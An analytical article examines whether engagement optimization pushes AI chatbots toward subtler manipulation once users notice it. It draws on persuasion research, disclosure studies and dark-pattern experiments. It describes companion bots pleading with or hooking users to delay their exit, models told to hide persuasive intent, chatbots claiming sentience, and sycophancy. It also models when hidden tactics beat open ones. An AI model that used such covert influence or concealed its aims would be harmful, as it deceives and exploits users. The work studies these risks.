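# Does users' detection of manipulation push optimized AI models toward subtler influence?

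## The prediction and the ideas behind it

AI companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so a user who stays longer is usually worth more to the company. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected the replies that popular companion apps give when a user says goodbye. One reply is a plea: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Another is a hook: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Both replies delay the user's exit. Almost anyone can see that the plea is meant to do this, while the hook passes for ordinary conversation. When the researchers tested both, paid participants pushed back against the plea far more often.

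General-purpose assistants use hooks too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a March 2026 update to a ChatGPT model that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable chatbot habits, counts cliffhangers and guilt language ("I thought you forgot about me") as engagement hooks, along with bland phrases like "I'm always here for you". Hooks therefore range from phrases that would put most people off to phrases that few would remember.

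Suppose a company tunes its chatbot to keep people talking longer. If users who recognize the plea get annoyed and leave, the plea scores badly and tuning removes it. The hook survives because users don't notice it. Over many tactics and millions of conversations, this process may produce a chatbot that manipulates people about as much as before, but in ways they don't notice. Every step of the argument for this prediction can fail, though the argument is easy to find convincing.

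### Terms

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, but add that for AI systems the steering is covert and the user cannot see the objective behind it. The definition used here omits these conditions because requiring covertness would make "manipulation will become covert" true by definition, and might exclude a clumsy plea just because it is clumsy. Influence is a wider category than manipulation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, accepts influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal.

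Detection means that a user notices the steering, even if they can't say how it works. A participant in Smith and colleagues' pilot study detected it in this sense when they felt that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

Two older ideas explain why detection might matter. Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to resist, often with anger and counterargument, when people feel a threat to their freedom to choose. Persuasion knowledge, a term from the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright (1994), is what people know and believe about the motives and tactics of those trying to influence them. Recognizing a tactic and feeling reactance don't always occur together. An experienced shopper may spot a sales tactic but feel no reactance because they expected it, while someone else may resist a pushy message without knowing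 which tactic it uses.

An optimizer is any process that keeps what scores well on a metric. Examples include training a model on users' ratings, a company's ordinary trial and error, and A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to two random groups of users and keeps the version that does better.

None of these processes requires the machine or the company to intend manipulation. Suppose some variants of a chatbot happen to end their replies with a hook, and people talk longer to those variants. A process that selects for longer conversations will keep them, even if nobody at the company ever reads a transcript. *Responsible Personalisation* argues that a design goal such as maximizing engagement implicitly puts influence ahead of the user's reflection. Smith and colleagues likewise warn that manipulation can emerge from "opaque system-level processes" without any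 malicious instruction.

Chat logs give some idea of which behaviors such a process might favor. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience were associated with conversations more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and infatuated users may well account for both the romantic messages and the longer conversations. But if the link is even partly causal, selection for length favors chatbots that flirt or profess feelings.

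### Three links, and what breaks them

The prediction needs three things to hold together:

1. Influence that users notice loses some of its effect on them, or provokes them into something costly, such as a bad rating or a cancelled subscription.
2. That cost reaches the metric within the metric window, the period over which the metric counts users' reactions.
3. The optimizer can find a subtler tactic that still works.

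There is decent evidence that noticing manipulation weakens its influence. In Smith and colleagues' main experiment, participants whose screen flagged the chatbot's tactics shifted their beliefs 78% less toward its hidden objective than participants who saw no flags. But noticing may not always have this effect, because people may see a tactic and enjoy it, or go along with it out of politeness or indifference. Subtlety is also a matter of degree, and people can notice a tactic without minding it much. In a separate experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, participants rated the goodbye hook as more manipulative than a neutral sign-off but expressed no greater intention to quit the app.

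Even if users do mind being manipulated, the company's metric may not capture it. A user might stay an extra twenty minutes tonight, feel used in the morning and cancel at the end of the month. The company would record a success if it measured session length but a loss if it measured monthly renewals. OpenAI has said that it measures success by return visits, not session duration (9to5Mac, 2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after it withdrew an overly flattering update, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Both are partly choices about the period over which to measure success.

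Measuring the metric over a longer window is probably often an improvement, but it also increases the penalty for manipulation that users detect. If the metric captures late harm only when users have noticed and resented it, a longer window strengthens the pressure toward subtlety. A longer window helps more clearly when it also captures harm that users never traced to the chatbot. For instance, people who sleep badly after long nightly chats may gradually use it less without knowing why.

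The search for a substitute can also fail. Some tactics, such as threats, have no subtle version because they work only if the user notices them. Sometimes a subtle version exists but is so weak that honest good service scores higher. The optimizer may also never find a subtle version, since it can select only from what it tries. An A/B test compares the few versions that somebody built, whereas model training tries a much wider range of wordings.

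Current language models seem able to conceal their attempts to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment with shopping assistants, detection fell to 9.5% when the models were instructed to hide their persuasive intent. Smith and colleagues made a similar change by hand. Users in their pilot recognized the chatbot's manipulation without help, which left the warning interface little to add, so the team made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. They did this to test the warnings fairly rather than to increase the chatbot's influence, but it is still a small example, carried out by people, of users' detection leading to subtler manipulation.

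### A score for each tactic

A little algebra shows how the links combine. Give each tactic three numbers:

- g, its average gain on the metric, taken over all users;
- d, the share of users who notice it;
- c, the detection penalty, which is how much the metric loses for each user who notices.

The tactic's score is then

score = g − d × c

The gain g already accounts for the tactic's reduced effect on people who notice it. If a tactic adds 20 minutes of conversation for users who miss it and nothing for users who notice it, and half of them notice, then g is 10. To avoid counting the same resistance twice, the penalty c covers only further damage, such as minutes lost because an irritated user closes the app early.

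Now compare a noticeable tactic (g1, d1) with a subtler one (g2, d2). The subtler one scores better when g2 − d2 × c is larger than g1 − d1 × c. Since d1 is larger than d2, this rearranges to

c > (g1 − g2) / (d1 − d2)

The right-hand side is the break-even penalty: the gain that the optimizer gives up by switching, divided by the detection that it avoids.

In an invented example, the noticeable tactic gains 10 minutes of conversation and 40% of users notice it, while the subtler one gains 7 minutes and 10% notice. The break-even penalty is the 3-minute difference in gains divided by the 0.3 difference in the share of users who notice, which is 10 minutes. The subtler tactic scores higher only if each user who notices reduces the metric by more than 10 minutes.

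| Detection penalty c | Score of noticeable tactic | Score of subtler tactic | Which one the optimizer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 12 | 7.5 | noticeable |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | noticeable |
| 5 | 8 | 6.5 | noticeable |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | either |
| 15 | 4 | 5.5 | subtler |
| 30 | −2 | 4 | subtler |
| 80 | −22 | −1 | neither |

The bottom row matters because an optimizer can also drop both tactics. If a plain goodbye scores 0, the subtler tactic scores higher until the penalty c exceeds 7 / 0.1, or 70. In this example, the prediction holds for any penalty between 10 and 70.

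The band shrinks quickly if the company has something better to offer than a plain goodbye. Say that an honest improvement, such as more useful answers, gains 5 minutes and offends nobody. Then the subtler tactic wins only for penalties between 10 and 20. Once the honest improvement is worth more than 6 minutes, no value of c lets the subtler tactic win: where the penalty is low, the noticeable tactic beats it, and everywhere else the honest improvement does. (This assumes that the optimizer has to choose one of the three. A chatbot could give better answers and add a hook, in which case the hook still pays for itself up to a penalty of 70.)

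The value of c need not be large, or even positive. It is near zero when people notice the manipulation but don't mind it, or when their anger doesn't affect the metric. It is negative when anger keeps them typing and the metric counts messages. In De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye experiment, anger led participants to send more messages and write more words, often to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. In their later experiment, the plea also raised people's stated intention to quit the app. A company that counts messages would therefore measure a gain from this irritation, one that counts minutes would measure little change, and one that counts subscribers would measure a loss.

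The subtler tactic can also have the larger gain. The real hook got more messages out of people than the real plea did, so g2 was larger than g1. In a case like that, the subtler tactic wins even if detection carries no penalty, so its success is not evidence that users' resistance pushed anyone toward it.

The formula makes at least two important simplifications. It uses a single penalty for both tactics, though people who catch a crude threat are probably angrier than people who catch a hook. With separate penalties, one compares g1 − d1 × c1 with g2 − d2 × c2, and there is no single break-even figure. The formula also treats d as fixed, though users presumably get better at spotting a tactic the more often they see it.

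### What detection can lead to

Subtler influence is only one of the things that can happen when users start to notice a tactic. There are five outcomes to keep in view:

- Influence becomes subtler. This needs a penalty above the break-even point, a workable substitute, and no honest alternative that scores better.
- The tactic stays the same but moves to users who do not notice it. A chatbot that adapts to each person can plead with those who fall for pleading and behave well with everyone else. The share who notice drops, though the plea is as crude as ever.
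- The optimizer settles on influence that users notice and like. The obvious candidate is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People may see perfectly well that a chatbot is buttering them up and give it a higher rating for that very reason. Then c is negative, and there is no pressure to hide anything.
- Manipulation declines, because the penalty is high enough to sink the subtle tactics too, or because honest service scores better.
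- Nothing changes. The penalty is too small, or it arrives after the metric window has closed, or the optimizer never tries an alternative.

One product can show several of these at once, with different users or different tactics. They are also hard to tell apart from the outside, because subtler influence, better targeting and a real decline in manipulation would all reduce complaints.

### Hidden fees and obvious scams

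Economists studied a version of this problem well before chatbots. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why honest competitors may not expose hidden costs and win over customers, even when customers dislike those costs. Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which are assumed for simplicity to cost the hotel nothing. Competition then pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. Suppose a rival hotel charges $100 with free extras, and advertises to warn everyone about the first hotel's charges.

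Educated guests understand the warning but do not switch hotels. They book the $80 room, bring a cell phone and take a taxi, which costs them $10 worth of inconvenience, and still end up $10 better off than they would at the honest hotel. The honest hotel has paid for a campaign that wins it no customers, a result Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

The result depends on how many guests are inattentive. If only some of them overlook the extras, the hotel collects less than $20 per guest on average and has to raise the room price to make up the difference. When half overlook them, the room costs $90, and an attentive guest who spends $10 to avoid the extras does no better than at the honest hotel. Hidden fees persist when more than half of guests are inattentive. In general, the threshold is the cost of avoiding the extra divided by its price. If all guests were attentive, they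 would assume the worst about any hidden price, so hotels would do better to reveal it.

The model's lesson that attentive customers don't necessarily protect the others still applies. In the model, attentive customers benefit from the others, who subsidize the cheap room. The same may be true of a free app that earns most of its money from its most attached users. Its warier users get the service and avoid the traps, so they have little reason to leave, and their noticing costs the company some revenue but doesn't force it to change.

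Gabaix and Laibson also cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. They believe that individual fees start out hidden and overpriced, then become more visible and cheaper with time. But the practice of hiding fees can outlast any particular fee, because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and, most importantly in their view, firms develop new ways to hide costs. This is close to the prediction about chatbots, with firms in the place of the training process. Their account of how hiding changes over time is a conjecture they add to their model, in which firms set prices and decide whether to hide costs only once.

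Scam emails are evidence that detection can instead favor less subtle manipulation. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, notes that 51% of the scam emails in one online collection mention Nigeria, a country many people associate with scams, and another 34% mention some other West African country. A scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would name almost any other place. But while sending the email costs almost nothing, each person who replies takes up hours of correspondence, and most back out before paying.

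Herley treats this as a sorting problem. Let G be the net gain from a person who pays and C the cost of pursuing one who doesn't. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would pay is above C / (G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, G has to be more than 99 times C. For this scam, Herley guesses that the share is closer to one in ten thousand, or lower. An absurd email helps because it drives off nearly everyone who would waste the scammer's time. A more plausible email would bring in more replies, including more from real victims, but less profit. In the score above, c is negative because each person who notices early saves the scammer work.

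This explanation is neat, but nobody has really tested it. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps most of the Nigerian emails come from beginners who copy an easy old format and mostly fail, while a smaller number of more plausible emails make the money.

Even if Herley is right about scammers, the argument doesn't apply well to chatbots. It depends on the cost of dealing with people who will never pay, and Herley notes that where an attack costs nothing, as with spam, "there's little point in restraint". One more conversation with a skeptical user costs a chatbot company very little, so the company has no comparable reason to scare skeptics away. It might have one if skeptics did harm in another way, such as by leaving bad ratings after a week of use. An off-putting first message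 that made them quit on the first day would then raise the average rating, provided that people who quit that early don't rate the chatbot.

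## How people respond when they notice an attempt to influence them

Psychologists and marketing researchers studied resistance to persuasion long before chatbots existed. Their work is mostly relevant to the first part of the prediction, that influence becomes less effective, or causes trouble for the persuader, once people notice it. Most of this work builds on Brehm's reactance theory or Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, which differ on what triggers resistance.

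### Reactance

Brehm assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things and to hold whatever opinions they like. When something threatens one of these freedoms, they feel driven to restore it. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on Brehm's theory, explains that this drive is stronger when the threat is more severe and when people think someone is trying to persuade them. People can react even against a favor if they feel pressure to return it.

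The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. After the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, underage college students drank more. People may also encourage others to do the forbidden thing, become hostile toward whoever threatened the freedom, or want the forbidden thing more. If nothing restores the freedom, they may give up and stop feeling reactance, so a user who shows no anger may still have minded the influence at first.

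*Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) reports an early test with female students at Duke University. Each student expected to write short essays on five issues and believed that another student, in a separate room, would choose which side they both had to defend. She then received a note about the first issue, federal aid to church-run schools. The experimenters had written the note, which always favored the side she already preferred. One version read "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you." The other read "I've decided we will both agree with this."

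Students who got the polite note moved 1.4 points further toward their own side on a 31-point scale. Students who got the command and expected to take orders on all five essays moved 4.2 points away from the view they had held minutes before. Those who got the same command but expected to choose their side on the other four essays barely moved. The groups rated the sender about equally likable and competent, so dislike of the sender doesn't explain the result well.

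Every student knew what the note's writer wanted, but the notes differed in how much freedom they left her, so noticing the influence was not enough to make her resist it. People are unusual in moving outright in the opposite direction from a message. Sensenig and Brehm presume that reactance more often just weakens a message's effect, because the message may also contain good information or come from an expert, or the issue may not matter much to the person.

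### Persuasion knowledge

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their model, people use this knowledge whenever they believe someone is trying to persuade them, even if they feel no threat to their freedom. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people combine it with what they know about the persuader and the topic. Someone buying an unfamiliar kind of product knows little about the topic and so relies more on judging the sales pitch.

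The most relevant part of the model here is the "change-of-meaning principle". Once people recognize an action as a tactic, it means something different to them, so they respond to it differently. For example, a user takes a chatbot's "one more thing" as ordinary conversation until they see it as a way of delaying their exit.

Friestad and Wright call people's response to an influence attempt "coping", which is broader than resistance. People use a sales attempt to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller. They may decide the seller is dishonest, competent, or both. According to Xing, they may even appreciate a skillful attempt as a "good move", and may go along with it because it suits their own goals.

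The 1994 paper also describes persuasion knowledge as changing over time. People learn about tactics from experience, observation and the surrounding culture, and they keep learning as adults because marketers keep introducing new tactics. Consumers are therefore "moving targets", and a finding about how well a tactic works may hold only for its time. Marketers' behavior also affects this learning, though *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2022) reports that the relationship is nonlinear. Xing gives an example from email marketing, where people learned to ignore obvious sales emails, so marketers turned to misleading subject lines. When people recognized those too, marketers turned to content that was useful in itself.

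### Whether the theories predict subtler tactics

Both theories mainly describe the person being influenced. Brehm's implies that people feel no reactance to influence they don't perceive as a threat, and Friestad and Wright's implies that a tactic seems innocent until people recognize it. Either gives a persuader a reason to be subtle, but someone or something still has to compare tactics and drop the ones that fail. In the prediction about chatbots, the optimizer does this, and the two theories explain only why users resist.

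Friestad and Wright come closer to the full prediction, because their persuaders can't rely on one tactic forever when the audience keeps learning. But the new tactic only has to be one that people don't yet resist. It may be well hidden, merely unfamiliar, or a fair argument that people don't mind recognizing. For example, Xing's email marketers tried deception and then tried being useful.

Taken alone, reactance theory implies that politeness is a better strategy than concealment. The polite note at Duke worked without hiding anything. Rosenberg and colleagues describe 11 ways to make a persuasive message more effective, nearly all of them by arousing less reactance. Several are as open as the note. A campaign can write "perhaps" instead of "must", offer several ways to comply, or add "but you are free to refuse". It can also warn people that the message may feel like a threat to their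 freedom, though experiments on such warnings have given inconsistent results.

Other methods on the list make influence harder to notice. A television drama about teen pregnancy gave viewers less sense that someone was trying to persuade them than a news broadcast did, and it increased women's intentions to have safe sex more. In a 1962 experiment, smokers were more receptive to a message playing down the link between smoking and lung cancer when they thought the speaker didn't know they were listening. The chapter recommends both techniques, with childhood vaccination as the example. So people who study reactance look for ways around it, and concealment is one of several they have found.

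The chapter also gives two reasons why a crude tactic might survive. The first is the "reactance decoy", in which people direct their resistance at an irritating first message and then resist the next one less. An optimizer that scored whole conversations might therefore keep an obvious tactic. The second reason comes from a set of studies in which people reacted against controlling messages when they felt safe and certain, but not when they felt uncertain. A chatbot that adapts to each user might therefore keep openly pressing the uncertain ones.

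### Tactics that people trust when they recognize them

Recognizing a persuasion tactic can also make the persuader more credible. Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017) describes research by Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson, who asked more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics. The consumers trusted promises to match a competitor's price or refund an unwanted product. They distrusted "limited time" offers and comparisons between a product and something unrelated, such as a precious jewel.

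Isaac and Grayson then showed people an advertisement for headphones. They asked some participants to consider why the company might have chosen its tactic, and others to think about what they look for in headphones. When the ad quoted favorable expert reviews, participants who thought about the tactic were more likely to view the ad favorably than those who thought about headphones. This effect did not appear when the ad used paid actors to play satisfied customers.

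The penalty c can therefore be negative for a tactic that people consider fair, so an optimizer might do better to use that tactic openly. This is good news only if people judge fairness accurately. Grayson suggests that people trust price matching partly because they can verify it, but users often can't check whether the expert reviews a chatbot presents are representative, or even real.

Many experiments activate persuasion knowledge by reminding participants that marketers want to manipulate them, which is likely to make them suspicious. *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) compared such prompts with balanced ones that mentioned both good and bad motives, and showed across three experiments with more than 2,500 participants that the two kinds can produce different amounts of skepticism. Studies that use one-sided prompts may therefore overstate how much people resist when they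 notice a tactic unaided.

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, argue that the field has documented many effects but still needs theory to explain them, and that it should look beyond traditional advertising, the setting to which most of its findings apply. Those findings may not apply to how people respond to a chatbot they have confided in for months.

### How strong resistance is on average

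*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, pools the results of many studies. In most of them, persuasion knowledge makes people cope more actively and think less well of what the marketer did, but the findings vary considerably.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) covers 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Language that threatened people's freedom increased anger (a correlation of 0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17) compared with milder language. Whether a message stressed gains or losses made no significant difference. People who felt more anger (−0.23) or had more negative thoughts (−0.18) were less persuaded. The effect of threatening language depended on the medium and on how repetitive the recommended behavior was.

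The evidence that wording affects anger is stronger than the evidence that anger reduces persuasion. Experimenters choose the wording, but they don't control what participants already believe, and someone's existing opposition to a message may both make them angry and keep them unpersuaded.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results generally fit reactance theory but differed a lot between studies, partly because of participants' age and gender and the type of sample. The same pushy sentence might therefore provoke more resistance from one chatbot's users than from another's.

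The largest of these reviews is about sponsored content, such as a blog post a company paid for. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and 57 data sets that compared people who saw a disclosure with people who didn't. The right-hand column below shows the average correlations converted into differences between the two groups, assuming groups of equal size.

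| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.257 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as skepticism | 0.110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility | −0.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude toward the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.05 |

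Disclosure had a moderate effect on what people understood, a small effect on what they thought of the brand, and almost none on what they intended to do. The figure for intentions comes from by far the largest sample, 137,601 people. The weak effect on intentions matters because many AI models are optimized using measures of behavior. A user may notice an assistant's attempt to influence them, trust it slightly less, and keep using it exactly as before.

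Understanding that an advertisement is meant to persuade seems to lower people's opinion of the brand more than recognizing that it is an advertisement. When Eisend and colleagues modeled the steps between disclosure and brand attitude, understanding the intent to persuade had an effect of −0.33, while recognition had a total effect of −0.02, which was not significant. The model rests on correlations, so the order of the steps is partly an assumption.

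Disclosures that came after the content also had a stronger negative correlation with brand attitude (−0.35) than all others (−0.05). People who find out only afterwards may feel tricked. If chatbot users react similarly, late detection could damage a company the most and also be the most likely to happen outside the period its metrics cover.

Disclosures hardly helped children and adolescents recognize advertising (an effect of 0.02, compared with 0.30 for adults) and did not lower their opinion of the brand. Over the years the studies covered, the damage to brands shrank, while the effect on persuasion knowledge held steady. People apparently kept noticing the influence but objected to it less, which would reduce the penalty for detection even if the tactics stayed the same.

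### Telling people what a campaign chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used live conversations to test the difference between knowing what a system is and knowing what it is for. They ran the test in late July 2026, days before the European Union's AI Act began requiring providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

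The 1,500 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, each rated one of 60 policies, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers chose these policies because chatbots had been relatively persuasive about them in earlier research. They instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it aimed to persuade. All participants learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

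One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a prominent label, before and throughout the chat, saying that the content was AI-generated. The third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. The researchers call this third condition intent disclosure. The chatbot had no information about which group each participant was in, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

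Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with intent disclosure. The label's failure to reduce persuasion is easy to explain, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with a chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Compared with the label alone, disclosing intent made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative, counterargued more, and felt colder toward the chatbot. Anger did not rise significantly and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. Psychologists usually measure reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, and here only the thoughts changed clearly. A company that looked for angry messages would have missed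 most of this resistance.

Participants who initially opposed the policy more were angrier and counterargued more, which supports the suspicion that prior opinions explain part of the link between anger and failed persuasion. Disclosing the intent to persuade had no detectably different effect on their anger or counterarguing than on other participants'.

If people saw the instructions, a campaign that measured opinions would find its effect halved, but one that counted messages would find a slight gain. Participants who saw the instructions sent 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 for those who saw no disclosure, and spent longer in the conversation. However, participants had to complete two rounds before they could move on, whereas real voters could have closed the window at once. Those who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger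 penalties against it, which would matter to a campaign concerned about its reputation.

The experiment is good evidence that fully informing people of a persuader's aims can weaken its influence, but it probably overstates what users achieve alone, because few people who sense that a chatbot is steering them can read its instructions. Smith and colleagues' warnings, which flagged tactics on screen during the conversation, reduced influence even more, but they also gave users information they would otherwise have had to work out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such disclosures.

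### When announcing the aim made little difference

Not every disclosure has this effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons, rated their confidence in it, and talked with a chatbot that argued against it. In the standard version, the chatbot answered their reasons with evidence. The researchers changed one feature at a time to see which ones the drop in belief depended on.

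In one variation, the researchers told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In another, they presented the exchange as a debate. The AI's effect on people's beliefs did not fall substantially in either case, or when the researchers made its replies about half as long or instructed it to inform people without trying to persuade them. The effect fell substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument.

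This may conflict with the British experiment less than it appears to. Costello and colleagues had calculated that 150 people in a variation and 350 in the standard version would give them an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, but they ended up with 132 and 333. They would probably have detected a loss as large as the one in Britain, but they could easily have missed a loss of a quarter of the effect.

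If the difference is real, the use of evidence can't fully explain it, because the campaign chatbot also argued with facts. But facts can probably resolve more of a dispute about a conspiracy theory than one about a policy. If someone believes that a photograph proves a hoax, and the chatbot explains the odd shadow in it, the explanation is equally good no matter who gives it or why. A campaign, however, can choose true facts that favor its side and leave out the rest, so a voter who learns of its purpose has a sound reason to give those facts less weight.

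The two groups of participants also learned different things. The Americans heard only that the AI would try to change their minds, which was obvious anyway once it began to contradict them. The British participants learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, which is a much better reason for distrust, and their disclosure concerned a campaign with a stake in the outcome. The secrecy seems too large a difference to ignore, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so only a study that revealed each separately could show how much it contributed.

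Persuaders whose purpose or methods would look bad, including most manipulators, probably have more to gain from hiding them than other persuaders do. A persuader with strong evidence and an acceptable purpose may lose little by stating that purpose openly.

### From correlations to a detection penalty

Correlations around 0.1 or 0.2 look negligible, and anger and persuasion, which have a correlation of −0.23, share only about 5% of their variation. If both follow a bell curve, about 43% of people who are angrier than average are still more persuaded than average, compared with 57% of calmer people.

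A small correlation can still mean a large proportional loss of influence, because a single message usually changes people's views much less than those views already differ from person to person. In the British experiment, disclosing intent had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.12. That correlation is close to the average for the effect of sponsorship disclosures on brand attitude, yet the disclosure removed half of the chatbot's influence.

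Most of this loss belongs in g, a tactic's average gain, so it can favor subtlety even when c is zero. Suppose a tactic loses half its effect on anyone who notices it, as the campaign chatbot did. If everybody notices it, it keeps 50% of its strength, and a tactic that nobody notices scores better as long as it is more than half as strong. If only 40% of people notice the obvious tactic and 10% notice the subtler one, the obvious tactic keeps 80% of its strength and the subtler one keeps 95%. The subtler tactic then has to be at least 84% as strong to score better, rather than just over half.

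In the earlier invented example, the subtler tactic did better only if the penalty c, which covers any further damage, exceeded 10 minutes. Suppose conversation lengths have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If a chatbot's users shortened their conversations by as many standard deviations as credibility fell on average in the sponsorship studies (0.27), the penalty would be about 5 minutes. If they behaved more like the people whose intentions hardly changed, it would be about 1 minute.

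Those averages include people who overlooked the disclosure. If only half of all participants noticed it, the loss for each person who did would be twice as large, roughly 11 minutes or 2 minutes. A loss of 11 minutes is just enough to favor the subtler tactic, but 2 minutes is far too small, so whether that tactic is favored depends largely on whether people who trust a product less also use it less.

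## Mild and aggressive dark patterns on websites

In website experiments, researchers can measure both sides of the trade-off by counting the people a tactic wins over and the people it drives away. A dark pattern is an interface or conversational design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2009.

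Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) compared a mild set of dark patterns with an aggressive one in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Their results are probably the best evidence that subtler manipulation can be more profitable, though the study did not examine any firm's profits.

### A sham offer of identity-theft protection

A survey company recruited a sample of adults that matched the American population. Participants spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then pretended to calculate a "privacy propensity score" and told all participants that they were unusually concerned about privacy and had therefore been signed up for a data protection plan. The plan would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month unless they cancelled. To make the bill believable, the researchers said they had worked out each person's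 mailing address. They admitted the deception at the end.

Participants could accept or refuse the plan, but the researchers randomly varied how hard it was to refuse:

- The plain version had two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline".
- The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was preselected, and "Other options". People who chose the second had to either accept after all or click "I do not want to protect my data or credit history". Those who still refused had to give a reason, and the suggestions included "My credit rating is already bad".
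- The aggressive version began with the same two screens. Three screens about the dangers of identity theft followed, each with a countdown that held people there for at least ten seconds. The next screen asked whether they were sure they wanted to decline, and the answer "No, cancel" signed them up. Those who got past it also had to give a reason.

| | Plain | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
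| Accepted, leaving out people who quit the survey | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11.3% | 25.5% | 37.2% |
| Quit during the offer | not possible | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Mood, from 1 (relaxed) to 7 (annoyed) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Wrote an angry comment | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

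The mild version more than doubled acceptance, and the aggressive version nearly quadrupled it. Of the mild version's 155 acceptances, 117 occurred on its first screen. Tripling the monthly price made no detectable difference in any version.

Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash. Sixty-five people quit it, giving up their payment for a survey they had nearly finished, while only nine quit the mild version. Only people who refused the plan were in a worse mood; those who accepted it after the aggressive screens were no more annoyed than those who accepted the plain offer. A firm that monitored users' anger would therefore mainly detect people it had failed to manipulate.

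It is less clear that detection caused the backlash. Luguri and Strahilevitz measured participants' mood and sense of freedom, but not whether participants had spotted a tactic. People who refused the aggressive offer also had to wait through at least 30 seconds of countdowns, and may have resented the delay more than the manipulation. People shown the mild version felt slightly less free, which suggests that some of them noticed the pressure without minding it much.

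### Testing the tactics separately

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested individual tactics. Strahilevitz (2022) described it to California's privacy regulator in a presentation also called *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Each participant saw an offer of one free month, followed by a fee of $8.99 or $38.99 a month, with zero to three dark patterns. The tactics included putting the price in small grey print, claiming that only three memberships were left, citing the number of other people who had accepted, shaming people for refusing, recommending or preselecting acceptance, and adding extra screens for people who tried to refuse.

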